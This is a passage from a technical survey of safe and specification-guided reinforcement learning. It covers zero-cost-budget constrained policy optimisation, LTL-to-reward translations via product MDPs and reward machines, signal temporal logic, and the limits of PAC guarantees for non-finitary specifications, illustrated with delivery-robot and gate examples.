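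The average cost doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO's average cost was 18 per episode, within the usual budget of 25, but about a third of the episodes contained a violation, and those episodes averaged roughly 56. Giving the existing methods a budget of 15 instead of zero made them less safe on the easier tasks without much gain in reward.

Lagrangian methods have particular difficulty with a budget of zero. The estimated cost is never below the budget, so the usual update can only raise the multiplier. The agent stays unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, and the update can't correct a multiplier that gets too high.

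Constrained policy optimisation can get stuck for a different reason, which Wagner and colleagues demonstrate with a small MDP. In a robot version of it, a gate leads to a yard where one turn reaches a customer and the other ends in a ditch. The best policy always goes through the gate and turns towards the customer, at no cost. A robot that starts by choosing at random sometimes ends up in the ditch, which puts it over its cost budget of zero, so it can only take recovery steps. As long as it sometimes turns the wrong way, going through the gate more often would raise the cost, so the updates never make it go through more often than it did at the start.

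SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring a smaller cost reduction at each update. It calculates the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, requires only a fixed share of it (75 per cent in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The robot at the gate can then use part of each update to learn which way to turn. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP the idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the best return among policies with that cost. If a zero-cost policy exists, the cost therefore approaches zero. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that the agent can evaluate the cost of any policy exactly. Wagner and colleagues also leave safety during training out of scope.

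The shortfall on the harder tasks is probably partly because a nearly safe agent rarely sees a violation. Wagner and colleagues suggest that sparse cost signals and noise from finite samples contribute to the shortfall in all the methods. Each of their updates used 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If one episode in a thousand contains a violation, 98 per cent of such batches contain none, and the agent learns nothing from them about what remains dangerous.

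In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) replace the expected cost with a richer signal, a risk score between 0 and 1 that is higher for larger and sooner violations. In the simplest case, a violation $N$ steps ahead gives a score of $\gamma^N$. When raising the reward would increase the risk, their method removes the conflicting parts of the reward and risk gradients before combining them. They prove that every such update raises the return and lowers the risk, provided that the steps are small enough, the dynamics are deterministic and the gradients are exact. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the method was safe from every state they tested and came within 1.05 per cent of the optimum on average. But a model-free agent has to estimate its gradients from samples, so the proof doesn't cover its actual updates.

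Even a perfect benchmark score does not rule out failures. Constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of zero on Hopper Velocity over the last 50 episodes of each run, 250 in all. If one policy had produced all of them, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than 1.2 per cent of episodes. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate after deployment.

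## How does a written specification guide learning without a model?

A cost budget limits harm, but somebody still has to design a reward for the task. A temporal specification, such as "never fall and eventually deliver", covers both. If engineers know the transition probabilities, they can compute the policy most likely to satisfy the specification. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers have extended this approach to unknown probabilities. They argue that describing whole runs is more natural than putting a reward on every transition, and that anyone can later check the policy against the specification. The learner also has the specification from the start, whereas it discovers ordinary rewards only by receiving them.

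### From a formula to a reward

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. The designer writes the specification, and a program translates it into an automaton.
2. The program pairs each state of the system with each state of the automaton. These pairs are the states of a new MDP, the product MDP.
3. The designer attaches rewards to the automaton's accepting states, or to transitions into them.
4. An ordinary algorithm, such as Q-learning, learns a policy for the product.

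For the delivery robot, the specification "G not fallen and F delivered" gives an automaton with three states:

- "Working": the robot has neither fallen nor delivered. Every run starts here.
- "Done": the robot has delivered and has not fallen. This is the only accepting state.
- "Broken": the robot has fallen. The automaton never leaves this state.

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often, which logicians call the Büchi condition. Here, this means reaching "done" and never falling afterwards. Suppose the robot has eight positions: the depot, the ledge path, four stretches of corridor on the long route, the door, and the ground below the ledge. The product then has 24 states.

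Bozkurt and colleagues give a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ for each visit to an accepting state and no reward in other states. They discount by $\gamma_B$ after an accepting state and by $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1, after any other state. Their experiments use $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$. With these values, a robot that delivers by the short route and then falls on its way back earns the following rewards.

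| Step | Position | Label | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depot | None | Working | 0 |
| 1 | Ledge path | None | Working | 0 |
| 2 | Door | Delivered | Done | 0.01 |
| 3 | Ledge path | None | Done | 0.01 |
| 4 | Below the ledge | Fallen | Broken | 0, and 0 ever after |

The return of this run is about 0.02. A robot that stayed at the door from step 2 onwards would earn 0.01 at every step, and its discounted total would be very close to 1.

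The robot is on the ledge path at steps 1 and 3, but in two different product states. A policy for the product, unlike one that depends only on position, can therefore act differently on the way out and on the way back.

The average return over many runs is close to the probability of satisfying the formula. For a robot that stops at the door, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long route almost 1, so the agent learns to take the long one. An ordinary discount factor could reverse this preference. With a single reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.95, the two-step short route is worth 0.81 and the five-step long route is worth 0.77. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that their own rewards favour the right policy once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

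### Why the learner needs no probabilities

If $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule and $L$ is the labelling function, the product's transition probabilities are

$$P^\times\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The only unknown on the right is $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the environment draws from that distribution whenever the agent acts. A program can therefore sample the product by sending the action to the environment, observing the next state $s'$, and using its label to update the automaton. The resulting pair of environment state and automaton state follows the product's transition distribution exactly, and the program doesn't have to calculate that distribution.

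For example, when a robot on the ledge path and in "working" heads for the door, it ends up in (door, done) with probability 0.9 and in (below the ledge, broken) with probability 0.1. The learner never receives these probabilities and sees only whether the robot arrived or fell.

Alur and colleagues show that the product can also include random moves of its own, as long as their probabilities don't depend on the environment's. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) update the automaton as the agent reads each label, so the program never has to list or store all the pairs in the product.

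### Automata that guess

Some formulas need a more elaborate automaton. For example, "F G up" requires a pendulum to eventually stay up for ever. No deterministic automaton with a Büchi condition can recognise this, because the pendulum's motion so far never determines whether its final upright stretch has begun.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this problem by guessing when the pendulum will stay up for good. It guesses by jumping to a second part, where it behaves deterministically and accepts only if the pendulum stays up from then on. Bozkurt and colleagues make the jump an extra action for the agent, which changes the automaton's state but not the pendulum's. If the pendulum drops after the jump, the guess was wrong, and the agent can't undo the jump until the next episode.

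Earlier work mostly used deterministic Rabin automata, which have a more complicated acceptance rule and whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In one of Hasanbeig and colleagues' tasks, the Rabin automaton has 11 states and the limit-deterministic one has 5, so the agent has fewer than half as many product states to explore.

Researchers have attached rewards to these automata in several ways. Hasanbeig and colleagues handle tasks with several recurring goals by rewarding each goal once per round, so the agent can't keep collecting reward by returning to the easiest one. In a scheme that Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues proposed in 2019, the run ends with probability $1-\lambda$ after each visit to an accepting state, and the agent earns a reward only if the run ends this way. A run with $k$ accepting visits earns the reward with probability $1-\lambda^k$, which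 approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the run in the table would earn this reward with probability 0.0199, which equals, to within rounding, its return under the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. Their $\gamma_B$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$, but they also discount slightly in the other states. They explain that without this extra discount, Q-learning can settle on wrong values. For instance, if every estimate starts at 1, no update will ever lower any of them.

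### Rewards for partial progress

An agent may almost never reach an accepting state by chance. If a task has ten stages and random exploration completes each with probability 0.1, only one episode in ten billion completes all ten.

A reward machine can reward the agent at each stage. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. Alur and colleagues define a reward machine as an automaton with a reward function attached to each state. The delivery robot's machine could give 1 point for collecting a parcel and 5 for delivering it, and subtract 20 for a fall. However, the designer has to choose these numbers, and a badly chosen penalty causes the same trouble as in any other reward.

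Because the machine's rules are known, the agent can also learn more from each step. When the robot crosses the ledge path, the program can work out what would have happened in every state of the machine and update its estimates for all of them. The agent then also learns about the return trip from a fall that happens before a delivery.

SPECTRL, a language that Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani published in 2019, lets a designer build long tasks from short ones. The designer can write the equivalent of "achieve delivered, then achieve home, ensuring not fallen". A compiler turns this into an automaton with some extra memory and generates rewards that increase as the agent gets closer to finishing the current stage.

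DiRL, which the same three researchers and Suguman Bansal published in 2021, splits the learning as well. It turns the specification into a graph where each node is a region to reach and each edge is the short task of getting from one region to the next without breaking a rule. The agent learns a separate policy for each edge. If $p$ is the estimated probability of completing an edge, DiRL gives the edge a length of $-\log p$, so the shortest path is the one most likely to succeed.

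Planning the whole path can raise the chance of success. Suppose the robot has a choice of two routes. On the first, it gets through the door out of the depot 99 per cent of the time, but the rest of the route works only half the time. The second has two stages that each succeed 90 per cent of the time. An agent that looks only one stage ahead picks the first route and succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time, while DiRL should find the second and succeed 81 per cent of the time.

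Signal temporal logic measures how well a run satisfies a specification. It replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities between measured quantities, and it includes time limits. The condition "$x$ is at least $c$" is satisfied to degree $x - c$. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the degrees they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.

Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.2 metres from the ledge, and must come within 0.5 metres of the door in the first minute. If it gets no closer than 0.35 metres to the ledge and comes within 0.1 metres of the door, its degree of satisfaction is

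$$\min(0.35 - 0.2,\; 0.5 - 0.1) = 0.15.$$

A positive degree means the run satisfies the formula. If the robot had come as close as 0.05 metres to the ledge, the degree would have been −0.15. An agent can therefore learn from how narrowly a run succeeded or failed, whereas a true-or-false result only distinguishes success from failure.

Derya Aksaray and colleagues adapted Q-learning to signal temporal logic in 2016. Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards, but how well a run satisfies the specification can depend on the run's single worst moment, so they had to use an approximation. Their method scores each run over a fixed number of steps.

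A high average degree doesn't guarantee safety. A policy with a degree of 0.05 on every run never violates the formula. Another policy, with a degree of 0.5 on nine runs in ten and −0.2 on the tenth, has a higher average of 0.43 but violates the formula on that tenth run. Aksaray and colleagues treat maximising the average degree and maximising the probability of satisfaction as separate problems.

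### What the experiments found

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 20 cells. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. It had to reach one of two kinds of safe cell and stay there, without entering an unsafe one. The shortest path from one corner carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the robot had learned a longer path that satisfies the formula with probability 1. Its estimates of the probability of success were least accurate in two cells with a 20 per cent risk, because returns there are either 0 or 1 and so vary widely between runs.

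The second task had six rules. The robot had to keep checking on a baby and going back to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult if the baby woke. The automaton for this task has 47 states, so the product has 940. The robot learned a policy in the same number of episodes, each now up to 1,000 steps long.

Hasanbeig and colleagues used a 100-cell grid where a robot had to keep photographing a target and delivering the pictures to a user without ever hitting an obstacle. When the robot moved exactly as commanded, it learned to satisfy the formula for this task with probability 1 after 260,000 episodes, or about half an hour of computing. When a fifth of its moves were random, the highest possible probability was zero, because every trip carried some risk of a collision and the formula required endless trips.

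In such cases the algorithm looks for the policy "closest" to satisfying the formula, the one whose runs reach as many of the accepting sets as possible. This is a weak substitute for safety because it may not distinguish a robot that crashes on one trip in ten from one that crashes on one trip in a million. Both have zero probability of satisfying the formula over an endless run, and both may reach the same accepting sets. A limit on the probability of a crash per trip would distinguish them.

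*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that aims to let an agent obey new formulas without further training. The agent trains on short tasks, each with one kind of place to reach and a set of places to avoid. When it receives a new formula, the formula's automaton supplies a sequence of such tasks. If the agent can't complete one in time, it tries an alternative. Its sensors report only how far it is from places to reach and from places to avoid, whatever their colour, which greatly reduces the number of situations it has to learn about.

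Most earlier methods give a positive reward for success and a negative one for failure, so the agent can trade safety for progress. Guo and colleagues instead train one value function for progress and another for safety. The safety function predicts the worst violation the agent will commit from its current state, and is a learned version of the safety value in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A Lagrange multiplier that varies by state then penalises violations.

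GenZ-LTL was tested on a simulated robot that moves among randomly placed coloured zones. One of the harder formulas requires the robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, then avoid green until it reaches yellow, and later go to green and avoid blue until it reaches magenta. The comparison included DeepLTL, which learns from whole sequences of subgoals, and GCRL-LTL, which chooses a sequence with a rule of thumb. Each method was trained with five random seeds and tested 100 times per seed on each formula.

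| Test | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on four harder finite tasks | 98% | 87% | 70% |
| Violations on the same tasks | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Violations when visiting two colours repeatedly and avoiding two | 7% | 39% | 37% |
| Violations when visiting three colours repeatedly and avoiding one | 3% | 38% | 40% |
| Violations when settling in one colour and avoiding three | 3% | 13% | 14% |

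The last three tasks are meant to run for ever, but Guo and colleagues stopped each run after 10,000 steps, ten times the length of a training episode. If the risk per step stays the same, a violation rate of 7 per cent over 10,000 steps becomes about 52 per cent over 100,000 and approaches 100 per cent on longer runs. On that assumption, the agent has zero probability of satisfying "always avoid yellow and magenta", although it is much safer than its competitors.

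Guo and colleagues call the places to avoid hard constraints, but the training only penalises violations, so it can't rule them out. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from treating safety separately. In a test with a forbidden zone between the robot and its goal, GenZ-LTL without its simplified sensors was still safer than DeepLTL, but the two differed both in the safety constraint and in GenZ-LTL's learning one subgoal at a time.

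### What the designer has to get right

All these methods rely on the labelling function being correct. If the robot's camera reports "delivered" at any red door, and a neighbour's red door is closer, the agent will learn to leave parcels there and, according to its labels, will satisfy the formula every time. Hasanbeig and colleagues allow labels to be random, as when a user moves around the building, but they still assume the agent observes the current labels correctly.

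Training also needs a way to reset the system. Alur and colleagues assume a simulator with a reset function, although they believe their results hold without one. In the first experiment of Bozkurt and colleagues, training could take up to 10 million steps. At one step per second, a real robot would need up to 116 days, and somebody would have to retrieve it whenever it got stuck.

The formula also has to express what the designer wants. The nursery robot must "eventually" notify an adult if the baby wakes, so it can wait an hour and still obey the rule. If the formula mentions only falls and deliveries, the delivery robot can knock people over without violating it. Guo and colleagues warn that a poorly constructed specification can lead to unsafe behaviour, and they leave it to users to write a good one.

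### Learning the specification from demonstrations

One response to this difficulty is to infer the specification from examples of people doing the task. Earlier methods often searched among formulas that fit templates supplied by the designer. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) infer an automaton directly. Their running example is an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order.

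The algorithm first arranges the recorded sequences of labels in a tree, with a branch wherever two demonstrations diverge. It then merges similar nodes until the tree becomes a compact automaton, which accepts the demonstrations and many other sequences. The automaton also records how often people chose each option, as a guide to their preferences.

Merging nodes can introduce unsafe behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the robot must leave any coral reef within one step, and in one demonstration it crosses a reef in a single step. If the algorithm merges the node before the reef with the node on the reef, the step onto the reef becomes a loop, and the automaton accepts runs that stay on the reef forever.

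Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by translating a hand-written safety formula into a second automaton. Their algorithm merges two nodes only if the safety automaton is in the same state at both. In the example, the safety automaton is in "clear" before the reef and "on coral" at the reef, so the algorithm keeps the nodes separate. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations are safe, the learned automaton never accepts an unsafe sequence. One could instead remove unsafe sequences at the end, but this can distort the learned preferences.

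Learning an automaton from demonstrations makes the task easier to specify, but somebody still has to write the safety rules. Even a hundred demonstrations that avoid coral don't show whether coral was forbidden or merely out of the way. Watanabe and colleagues also plan with a known model of the robot and its surroundings, although a model-free learner could in principle use the learned automaton in a product MDP.

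### Violations during learning

Even a correct formula doesn't protect the agent while it learns. "Never fall" forbids falls but doesn't specify which actions cause them, so without a dynamics model the robot has to learn this by falling. In the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, a violation sends the automaton to a state with no further reward, and the agent learns to avoid violations by losing that reward. If the delivery robot trained for 100,000 episodes and tried the short route in one in twenty, it would fall about 500 times.

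All three experiments took place in a simulator, where these violations do no damage. Treating safety separately, as Guo and colleagues do, reduces violations by the trained agent but doesn't prevent them during training, when each violation ends the episode.

For a robot that has to learn in the real world, a designer can divide the specification into two parts. If the designer knows enough about the dynamics to build a shield, the shield can enforce "never fall" from the first step. The robot can learn "eventually deliver" by trial and error, since a failed attempt doesn't violate that requirement.

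## What can specification-guided learning not guarantee without a model?

A designer who has written "never fall and eventually deliver" will want to know how long the robot must train before its policy is close to the best one. The designer can calculate this in advance from the size of the problem for a limit on discounted cost, if slightly exceeding the limit is acceptable, but not for most temporal specifications. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee across all environments if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps $H$ is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

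"Stay upright for the next 100 steps" is finitary, with $H = 100$. "Never fall" and "eventually deliver" are not, because a run with no fall in a million steps can still fail, and a run with no delivery in a million steps can still succeed. For formulas like these, no number of samples is enough in every environment, even among environments with only three states and two actions.

### Two worlds that look alike

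The proof uses two tiny MDPs. In both, a robot stands at a gate, $g$, and can push left or right. Most pushes leave it there. In the first MDP, pushing left takes the robot home, to $h$, with probability $p$, and pushing right sends it into a quarry, $q$, with probability $p$. In the second, the two directions are swapped. The robot can't leave $h$ or $q$ once it gets there. Its specification is "never reach $q$", and it doesn't know which MDP it is in.

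In each world, always pushing towards home satisfies the specification with probability 1. The argument that no learner can reliably find this policy has three steps.

1. Under any policy the robot leaves the gate sooner or later. The push that takes it home in one world would have sent it into the quarry in the other, so a policy's probabilities of success in the two worlds add up to 1. No policy can be within $\epsilon < 1/2$ of the best in both.
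2. If no push during training moved the robot, the data are equally likely in both worlds. Any policy the learner then chooses is good in at most one of them, so in at least one world the learner chooses a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
3. With $N$ pushes, the probability that none of them moves the robot is $(1-p)^N$.

In one of the two worlds, the learner therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. Keeping this down to $\delta$ requires

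$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 230 samples at $p = 0.01$, 2,302 at $p = 0.001$ and about 2.3 million at $p = 0.000001$. A PAC guarantee requires an $N$ chosen without knowing $p$, but any $N$ is too small if $p$ is small enough. For example, with ten million samples and a $p$ of one in a billion, the learner has at most a 50.5 per cent chance of a good policy in the worse of the two worlds.

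A simulator doesn't help, because the bound already covers a learner that can query it from any state and spends every query at the gate. Yang and colleagues state their theorem for such learners and treat an agent that can only move forward or reset as a special case. A faster simulator provides more samples, but nobody can say how many are enough. Reading the value of $p$ in the simulator's source code would solve the problem, but the designer would then have a known model.

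To cover every other formula that isn't finitary, they prove that each has a pattern of labels that gives one verdict if a run repeats it forever, but leaves the opposite verdict possible after any finite number of repetitions. For "never fall", the pattern is a safe step, and a later fall reverses the verdict. For "eventually deliver", the pattern is a step without a delivery. They then build a larger version of the gate problem around this pattern.

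At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved the narrower result that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of "always" specifications as a whole. A robot version of their example has two parking places. One is perfectly safe, and the ground under the other gives way with a small probability at each step. The learner can find out which is which only by falling, whereas at the gate it could also find out by getting home.

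### Why discounted costs escape

The gate does not cause this problem for a discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $p = 0.000001$, pushing the wrong way forever has an expected discounted cost of about 0.0001 falls. A learner that never finds out which direction is right therefore loses almost nothing by this measure, even though the same policy violates "never reach $q$" with probability 1.

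Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a slightly wrong model is always nearly the best in reality. The simulation lemma shows that discounted rewards are robust. Michael Littman and colleagues showed in 2017 that temporal specifications are not robust, using an example that Alur and colleagues adapt.

Suppose a robot can stay parked on firm ground, where it never falls, or leap off a ledge, which always ends in a fall. Its learned model wrongly includes a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step while parked, and a one-in-a-million chance that a leap lands the robot somewhere it can never fall from. Under this model, staying parked forever ends in a fall with probability 1, while leaping ends in a fall with probability 0.999999, so the best policy is to leap. In reality, leaping instead of staying parked lowers the probability of satisfying "never fall"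 from 1 to 0.

The error comes from planning over an endless run, where even a tiny risk of failure at each step makes eventual failure certain. More data would shrink the error, but any error above zero would still be harmful here.

### Fifteen algorithms at the gate

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms need more samples as $p$ falls. They combined five ways of attaching rewards to an automaton, including Bozkurt and colleagues' method, with three learning rules to get fifteen algorithms. One of their two test environments was the gate problem, with the formula "eventually reach $h$". They used five values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each setting, they trained the algorithm repeatedly and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

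They show detailed results for one algorithm and report that the others behaved similarly. At every value of $p$, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but it took more samples when $p$ was smaller. The second environment, a grid world, led to the same conclusion. Someone who doesn't know $p$ can't tell which of these curves a given environment will follow, or therefore when to stop.

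The paper says that the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 "grows exponentially" as $p$ decreases, but the theorem's bound grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, from 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ to 1,609 at $p = 0.001$. The wording probably reflects the choice of test values. Each value of $p$ was about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so a quantity proportional to $1/p$ would grow by a factor of 3.2 at each step, which is exponential in the number of steps.

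The bound is only a minimum, and the algorithms may well have needed more. But the researchers chose settings that let every algorithm converge within 100,000 steps, which leaves little room for exponential growth in $1/p$.

### What is lost in translation to a reward

Most specification-guided methods convert the formula into a discounted reward. Algorithms for discounted reward have PAC guarantees, but these don't carry over to the original formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward gives the right optimal policy for "eventually deliver" in every environment, even if the reward may depend on the whole history of the run. The same holds for "never fall".

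Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering its parcel. It can throw the parcel over a fence, which delivers it at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys it. It can also wait at a gate that opens with probability 0.001 at each step, and then deliver the parcel for certain. To satisfy "eventually deliver", it should wait.

| Discount factor | Chance per step that the gate opens | Value of throwing | Value of waiting |
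|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising the discount factor solves the problem for the first gate, but it returns with a slower gate. For the same reason, the discount factor that Bozkurt and colleagues need depends on the environment.

Alur and colleagues also consider learners that work in a modified MDP, such as the product of the original MDP and an automaton. They prove that if each step in the modified MDP uses at most one step of the real system, no conversion of "never fall" to discounted reward can ensure that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula.

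Limit-average reward, the long-run reward per step, does not penalize delay. If the robot earns 1 for every step after a delivery, a run averages 1 if it includes a delivery, however late, and 0 otherwise. The expected average is therefore the probability of satisfying the formula. For "never fall", the robot earns 1 for each step until it falls. Alur and colleagues prove that this approach works in every environment. This result also implies that limit-average reward can have no PAC guarantee, because such a guarantee would carry over to "never fall", which has none.

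Recurring tasks are harder. Suppose the robot must return to its charger infinitely often and earns a reward of 1 for each visit. Under one policy, the robot breaks down at the start with probability 0.1 and otherwise visits the charger every second step, so its average reward is 0.45 per step. Under another, it never breaks down and visits every hundredth step, so its average is 0.01. The first policy earns more, but only the second always satisfies the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels can handle this task in every environment. They leave open whether a machine that also reads the system's states and actions could do so for all of LTL.

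### An answer that arrives in the limit

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that such a machine exists for every LTL formula and that it needs memory. The paper first shows that a reward without memory can fail even if the designer knows every probability. For example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. If it makes the visit and then stays at home forever, its long-run average reward is the same as that of a car that never went, because a single visit has no weight in an infinite average.

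The paper's reward machine records every transition the agent has seen. From this record, it finds loops of states and actions that appear to satisfy the formula if repeated forever. The agent earns 1 per step while it follows one of these loops. If it leaves the loop, it earns nothing until it discovers a new transition. A loop may have an exit that the agent hasn't seen yet, but if the agent repeats the loop forever, it will find the exit with probability 1, and the machine will then update its record. Apart from a set of runs with probability zero, every run with an average reward of 1 satisfies the formula.

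The machine can be enormous because it needs a separate state for every possible record. The delivery robot's product has 24 states and two actions, which gives 1,152 conceivable transitions and about $10^{347}$ conceivable records, though most could never arise. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a machine the size of the automaton is enough.

The same paper proves that an agent can learn the best policy for any LTL formula in the limit, which settles a second question from Alur and colleagues. In round $k$, the agent runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with a discount factor of $1 - 1/k$, a tolerance of $1/k$ and a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. The expected number of failed rounds is at most about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the agent produces is optimal.

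Nobody can tell from the data when that round has come. At the gate, an operator who stops training before any push has moved the robot may have the best policy or the worst one. The paper states that no finite-time guarantee is possible for its algorithm.

### Setting a deadline

The simplest way to restore a guarantee is to change the specification. Suppose the robot at the gate only has to stay out of the quarry for the next 1,000 steps. Pushing the wrong way then fails with probability at most $1{,}000\,p$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the direction doesn't matter if $p$ is 0.00005 or less, and for any larger $p$ about 46,000 pushes are enough at $\delta = 0.05$. The designer can set the number of pushes without knowing $p$, because the deadline keeps the risk within the tolerance when $p$ is very small.

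Yang and colleagues prove the general case by combining the system with an automaton for the formula and applying an existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length. The resulting bound on the number of transitions is finite but can be very large. With 100 states in the combined system, 10 actions, a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about $10^{14}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

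A less abrupt change is to give distant events less weight. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition under which this works. An objective assigns a score to each run. If for every $\epsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs that agree for their first $H$ steps have scores within $\epsilon$ of each other, the objective has a PAC guarantee. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the objectives that meet this condition are the finitary ones. "Never fall" violates it, since two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

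Discounted rewards meet the condition, as do Bozkurt and colleagues' objective for any fixed discount factors and geometric LTL, a variant from Littman and colleagues in which each operator expires after a random number of steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees only that a finite number of samples is enough, with no polynomial limit on that number, and the proof treats every possible history of $H$ steps as a separate state.

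These guarantees apply to the modified score, which can differ sharply from the probability of satisfying the formula. With $p = 0.000001$ and the discount factor of 0.99 that Bozkurt and colleagues apply after accepting states, always pushing towards home scores 1 for "never reach $q$", and always pushing towards the quarry scores 0.9999. A learner could therefore return the second policy and satisfy its PAC guarantee with a tolerance of 0.01, even though that policy enters the quarry with probability 1.

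Another option is to keep the formula and accept whatever accuracy the data support. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues for "eventually" formulas that runs for a set time and then returns a policy and its $\epsilon$. In the worst case $\epsilon$ is 1, which gives no guarantee about the policy.

### Knowing something about the probabilities

A designer who wants to keep both the formula and the PAC guarantee has to supply a fact about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability, $p_{\min}$. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,302 pushes are enough at the gate.

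Knowing $p_{\min}$ also lets a learner rule out transitions. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.001 and an action can cause a fall, the chance that a robot tries it 10,000 times from the same state without falling is less than 1 in 20,000. Without $p_{\min}$, the action could still carry a small risk of a fall even after 10,000 safe tries. But the value of $p_{\min}$ is hard to justify, because the designer has to vouch that no possible fault is rarer than one in a thousand.

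*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the $\epsilon$-recurrence time. Under any policy with a fixed action in each state, the system eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's recurrence time is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, a run of length $T$ visits every state in one of these sets twice. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such time over all these policies. After $T$ steps, the system has very probably settled into the behaviour it will continue for ever. At the gate with $p = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, $T$ is about 3,000.

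Their algorithm takes $T$ as an input and builds a model as it goes. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and treats an action in a state as known once its count reaches a threshold. Until then, the model assumes that the action guarantees success. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for $T$ steps from the start, and updates the counts. It stops when the policy can no longer reach anything unknown within $T$ steps. With high probability, the result is within $6\epsilon$ of the best, after a number of samples polynomial in $T$, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

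The optimism makes the agent explore, which is dangerous outside a simulator. A robot that has never driven off the ledge would assume that doing so satisfies the formula. The algorithm is also much more demanding than the gate problem requires. It aims to estimate every probability to within $\epsilon/(|S|T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. At the gate, this tolerance is about 0.0000056, and reaching it takes more than 100 million pushes in each direction.

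Perez and colleagues show that $p_{\min}$ gives an upper limit on the recurrence time:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\epsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

At the gate, with $p_{\min} = 0.001$, this limit is about 22 billion steps, although the true recurrence time is about 3,000 steps. The limit is so large because it has to cover the case where the robot must make three one-in-a-thousand moves in a row. A designer who knows only $p_{\min}$ has a guarantee in principle, but could hardly use it with this algorithm.

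For "eventually" formulas, a limit on the average time to the goal is also enough. If the best policy's successful runs take at most $D$ steps on average, then at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of them take longer than $D/\epsilon$. A designer who knows that $D$ is 100 can set a deadline of 2,000 steps and lose at most 5% of the success probability. A limit on average time doesn't directly help with "never fall", because that task is never completed.

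The designer may instead know the system's graph, meaning which transitions have a probability above zero. According to Perez and colleagues, a 2014 algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu relies on knowing this graph. At the gate, the designer can read the answer from the graph before the robot's first push.

The table shows what each addition does for the gate, with $\delta = 0.05$. The last column gives a sufficient number of pushes if the learner uses the information directly.

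| What the designer supplies | What it says about $p$ | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline of 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.05 | Nothing | About 46,000 |
| Smallest transition probability of 0.001 | At least 0.001 | 2,302 |
| Recurrence time of 3,000 steps, for $\epsilon = 0.05$ | At least about 0.001 | About 2,300 |
| Average of at most 1,000 steps to get home under the best policy | At least 0.001 | 2,302 |
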